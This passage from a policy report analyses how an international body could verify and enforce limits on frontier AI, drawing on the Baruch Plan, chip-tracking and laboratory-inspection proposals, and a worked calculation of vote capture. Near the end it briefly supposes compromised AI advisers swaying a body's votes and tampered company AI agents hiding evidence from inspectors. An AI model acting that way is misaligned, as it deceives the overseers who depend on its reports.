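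A shared agency with limited powers would also work better if progress were slow, since it could correct its standards before they became outdated. During an intelligence explosion, its rules might always come too late. It could still be useful if it had access like METR's to every leading developer, because governments would not have to guess as much about what their rivals were doing.

Bodies led by the United States or China would be least dangerous while the two countries still had to compete for members. If one leader pulled far ahead, it would soon need little from its members, and they would depend on its goodwill for access.

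Fast progress would make a ban on superintelligence more urgent but leave less time to negotiate one. If the speed came from better algorithms, the ban would also be harder to enforce. Slow progress would give governments more time to build an inspection system, but it would be harder to justify restricting research for decades.

The choice matters most for a multinational project. If a single project will dominate anyway, it is probably better for several democracies to control it than one government, provided the other members can restrain the strongest. If progress is slow and widely shared, a multinational project would merge developers that could have kept competing, creating the concentration of power it was meant to prevent. MacAskill's deadline for new arrangements would reduce that danger only if the members had a way to break up the monopoly when the deadline came.

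## Can a body enforce limits without ruling?

A body with the power to stop the United States or China from building a forbidden AI system could also use that power against everyone else. Supporters think a good design could make the body strong enough to stop a violator but unable to dominate. Sceptics doubt that any design can do both. American and Soviet diplomats had much the same argument about atomic energy in 1946.

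### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had 12 member countries. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, including all plants that made dangerous quantities of bomb material. The authority would spread its plants around the world. It would license and inspect safer activities, such as research reactors. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch argued that it had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognise misuse.

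Baruch expected the authority's ownership of dangerous plants to make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run such a plant, inspectors who found someone else running one would not have to work out what it was for. But a government could still seize one of the authority's plants on its own territory, and Baruch thought it might have a bomb within 12 months. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no country could veto. The earlier American report on which he based much of his plan had deliberately avoided both enforcement and the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

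The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to destroy their bombs before signing a treaty on controls. On 5 March 1947 he told the Security Council that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of a majority in the authority, which might make one-sided decisions, and so could not let the authority decide the fate of its economy (Wanganui Chronicle, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, 1947). He also objected to giving inspectors unlimited access and insisted that only the Security Council, where his country had a veto, should punish violators.

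His fear of being outvoted was reasonable. At the end of December 1946 the Commission had approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still failed, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

A fairer voting rule would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years after the talks, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The American government was also unwilling to disarm first. It was rapidly demobilising its army and feared the Soviet troops in Europe, according to a history published by OSTI, a US government information office.

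The two sides disagreed less about inspection than about punishment. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, after a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that his country seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin may have mainly wanted to look reasonable. Even if both governments had been sincere, they would still have disagreed about who should control punishment and who should disarm first.

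Baruch's proposal to abolish the veto also had a practical weakness. As Time magazine pointed out, a country willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too. Abolishing the veto would have removed a legal obstacle to enforcement, but other countries would still have had to impose sanctions or go to war.

### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. An AI treaty would have this problem if the leading country could keep using its best models until inspections of everyone else were working. Boudreaux and colleagues add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other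 and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

Hatz also draws a more hopeful lesson from work by Zaidi and Dafoe. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. A serious AI accident could create a similar opportunity, though governments might then accept emergency powers without examining them closely.

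Baruch's shortcut for inspectors would be harder to use for AI. It would require one international project with a monopoly on training frontier models. Even then, inspectors who found a large private data centre would have to establish whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. There might also be less time to respond. Baruch counted on having months between the seizure of a plant and the first bomb, but thieves who stole the weights of a finished model could use it as soon as they had enough chips. Punishment might come too late, so an enforcement body would be under pressure to control the hardware in advance, which would give it more power over countries that had done nothing wrong.

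### What inspectors would have to see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four questions. Inspectors must establish whether each owner has described its use of chips accurately, whether that use follows the rules, whether known data centres are also doing something undeclared, and whether there are hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching it on three of these questions but a 30 per cent chance on the fourth, their real chance would be about 30 per cent.

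| Check | What inspectors learn | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | Who could train a large model | Low to moderate | Could start now |
| Measuring power, heat and network traffic | How hard the chips are working | Low to moderate | Gives clues now, but a government might fool it |
| Limiting data links between groups of chips | Whether the groups could train a model together | Moderate | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
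| Repeating samples of training | Whether training records are true | High, unless a secure site hides the details | Needs sites that both sides trust |
| Reading records made by the chips | Which programs ran | Potentially very high | Existing chips are probably not secure enough |
| Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers | Whatever staff know and will tell | High for the people involved | Could start now, with uncertain results |
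| Placing inspectors in laboratories | What research is under way | Very high | Could start now if governments agreed |

Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that they count the chips in each one and install cameras to check that none leave. They could then look for hidden data centres by comparing these counts with chipmakers' production and sales records. The comparison would be incomplete at first, because smugglers have already moved many chips.

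Power use can show that a data centre is busy, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could reliably distinguish training from other work if a government were trying to disguise the training. Limits on data links are more promising, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. Inspectors might let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text to users but not to join a large training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow its technical body to impose such limits.

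To check training records, inspectors could repeat random parts of the training and see whether they got similar results. They would need the company's code, data and model weights, which a rival government would want. Baker and colleagues propose doing the checks in a secure building. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, and the inspected side would control what information left the building, so that little more than the verdict could get out.

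Chips could also keep signed records of the programs they run. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but Baker and colleagues found that chipmakers have a mixed record on security. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security component. Hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

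Research is much harder to monitor than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods for monitoring it. The paper cites an analysis of the new techniques behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the techniques with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody can reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers would eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

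Some of Scher's methods target people instead of chips. They include monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and undercover operations. Rewards for whistleblowers would be less intrusive and have a strong precedent. The US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. AI systems may soon do most AI research, and people would object less to inspectors reading an AI's work than to inspectors reading a scientist's messages. However, copies of an AI are much easier to hide than a team of scientists.

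### Inspecting whole laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments do not have to wait for better technology, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine equipment and read code, work logs, internal messages and records of computing use, but not change anything. According to the commentary, most AI companies already record much of this information, so giving inspectors access could be simple.

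Inspectors with this much access could enforce detailed rules that they could not enforce by counting chips. For example, they could look at the jobs using the most computing power, check whether AI agents were designing their own successors, and limit how long agents worked without supervision.

Inspections would expose the companies' secrets. According to the commentary, governments can already steal them, because staff change jobs, companies share information widely inside the firm and hackers are hard to keep out. This is only partly convincing, since theft takes effort and may miss important details, whereas inspectors would have permanent access to nearly everything. The commentary also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades. But reading a laboratory's code shows an inspector how it trains its models, while counting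 warheads doesn't show how to build them.

Whole-laboratory inspection would also give the American and Chinese governments detailed knowledge that no other government had. If the two made a deal, the inspections would do nothing to protect countries such as Brazil or Norway. Including inspectors from other countries could reduce this danger, but each added country would be another possible source of leaks.

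Most of this research addresses technical problems rather than political ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, but only with strong political will and access to the monitored countries. Where the technology is not ready, they usually propose physical access instead. A treaty signed soon would therefore probably need more intrusive inspections than one signed after several years of research.

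Inspections might also have to become stricter over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower. The two can keep cooperating as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from the agreement. But computing power continues to grow during the pause, so a secret project can reach the paused frontier sooner, leaving others less time to respond. In the paper's example, cooperation is possible for 18.9 months. Joint progress on verified safety research extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. A body could slow the growth in computing power by limiting chip production, but that would give it power over much more of the economy.

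### Limiting what the body can do

A narrow mandate reduces what anyone can gain by capturing the body. Baker and colleagues would monitor only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would leave ordinary companies and home computers alone. But the body would miss dangerous work on a smaller scale, and its limits would become outdated as training got cheaper. Baker and colleagues doubt that any rule could hold back a particular AI ability forever, so they suggest using the delay a rule provides to prepare defences against it.

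A body's mandate can also grow, as the Financial Action Task Force's did. A treaty could require national parliaments to approve any new power for the body. But it might then have no authority over a new danger, such as AI that improves mainly through use rather than training, until dozens of parliaments had voted.

Separating inspection from enforcement, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, keeps dishonest inspectors from punishing anyone by themselves. It also slows enforcement, and Baruch warned that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." One compromise is to match the response to the evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors with ambiguous findings first ask for an explanation, then investigate further, and only later seek a temporary pause or partial penalties.

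A chip that stopped working without a regularly renewed licence would remove the separation by enforcing the rules automatically, but it would carry the same risk of blackmail as the draft ban's remote off switch. Baker and colleagues describe a safer version in which the owner's own chips issue the licences while inspectors monitor all communication with those chips. Inspectors would know about every licence but could not refuse one. They would have to persuade governments to act against a violator, which is slower but gives inspectors much less power to misuse.

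Shared keys let several countries control a system together. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that one could stop another's AI development by withholding its key. That would protect every member against a rival's secret project but also let every member blackmail the others. The two-thirds rule in Forethought's plan would avoid this, because no founder alone could unlock the model or block its use. Shared keys also depend on hardware that keeps them secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's private key could make the chip report a false location.

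### Courts, exits and expiry dates

A court can stop an unjustified order, but it is most useful if it rules before the order takes effect. Yassin Kadi waited about seven years for the European Union's highest court to rule on the freezing of his assets. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches in advance. This would make it harder for a government to use inspections to harass a rival. But the host could delay the judge's appointment, and a search delayed by a hearing might find nothing.

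The chemical weapons treaty has the opposite problem. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so. A strong right to inspect is of little use if governments don't invoke it for fear of offending one another or inviting the same treatment. Giving a judge the power to order inspections wouldn't solve this, because the judge could order one only if someone asked.

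Exit rights let countries leave a body that acts against their interests. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, international law generally allows it only if the members intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Leaving out an exit clause can therefore prevent countries from leaving.

Finke recommends letting countries leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took roughly that long, so if a country outside the treaty started building one, members could leave in time to keep up. In a study of 86 agreements, only 28 per cent of the notice periods were four months or shorter.

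As with Altman's forum, an easy exit would protect the United States better than it would protect countries that rent their AI. The United States could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a decision, while those countries would need a treaty that let them keep the services they already had. Governments can also disagree about whether an exit is valid. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but North Korea has built nuclear weapons anyway.

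An expiry date forces those who want to keep the body's powers to win a vote to renew them. Finke suggests a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely developing more advanced AI. But companies could use the term to prepare to race once it ended, and everyone with money at stake would know when to lobby. A country that expected to be further ahead by then might also refuse to renew on fair terms.

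### An illustrative calculation

Requiring more votes before a body can act lowers the risk of capture but raises the risk of deadlock. As an illustration, suppose that a body has nine equal members, that six must agree before it can act, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* members are captured is C(9, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(9 − *k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from nine. For six members this is 84 × 0.000064 × 0.512, or about 0.28 per cent. Adding the chances for seven, eight and nine gives about a 0.3 per cent chance that enough members are captured to control the vote.

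Now suppose the body needs to stop a dangerous project, and each member has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. Four refusals block action. The chance of four or more is about 8.6 per cent, 28 times the chance of capture. The table shows how both risks change with the voting rule.

| Members needed to act | Chance that enough are captured | Chance that a needed action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
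| 6 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 56% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 87% |

A body can require more votes for decisions that would do more harm if they were mistaken. Five members might be enough to order a two-week pause, while a permanent shutdown might need seven. Someone could still abuse short pauses by repeating them, so the treaty would have to limit how often the body could order one.

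If all nine members follow the same AI adviser, and a compromised adviser can sway them all, a 20 per cent chance that the adviser is compromised means a 20 per cent risk of capture. This is about 65 times the risk with independent members. Changing the voting rule would not help, because the adviser could deliver all nine votes.

Using different suppliers helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose three suppliers each advise three members, and each supplier has an independent 20 per cent chance of being compromised. Two compromised suppliers would control six of the nine votes, so the risk is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 per cent. The real risk could be higher, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. More suppliers would also see the body's confidential data, and members would need people who could judge between conflicting advice. The AI Frontiers suggestion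 that inspectors might use a company's own AI agents to search its records calls for the same caution, because agents the company had tampered with could hide the evidence inspectors wanted.

The 20 per cent figures are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. If each member had a 30 per cent chance of being captured, the risk under the six-member rule would be 2.5 per cent, eight times as high. The calculation also covers only one occasion. If a fresh risk of 0.3 per cent arose every year, the chance of at least one capture in 30 years would be about 9 per cent.

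Even without AI, independence is the most doubtful assumption, as it was in MacAskill and Hadshar's calculation. A government trying to buy control would also choose the six cheapest members, not six at random. It would try hardest when the decision mattered most, as the United States seems to have done with aid to Security Council members.

The members are not really equal either. If the body ordered an American data centre to shut down on the votes of eight other countries, and the US government refused, those countries would have to enforce the order themselves, like the other members of Baruch's authority. They would do this mainly by withholding chips and equipment. Once the United States no longer needed those, the body could publicise the violation but not stop it.
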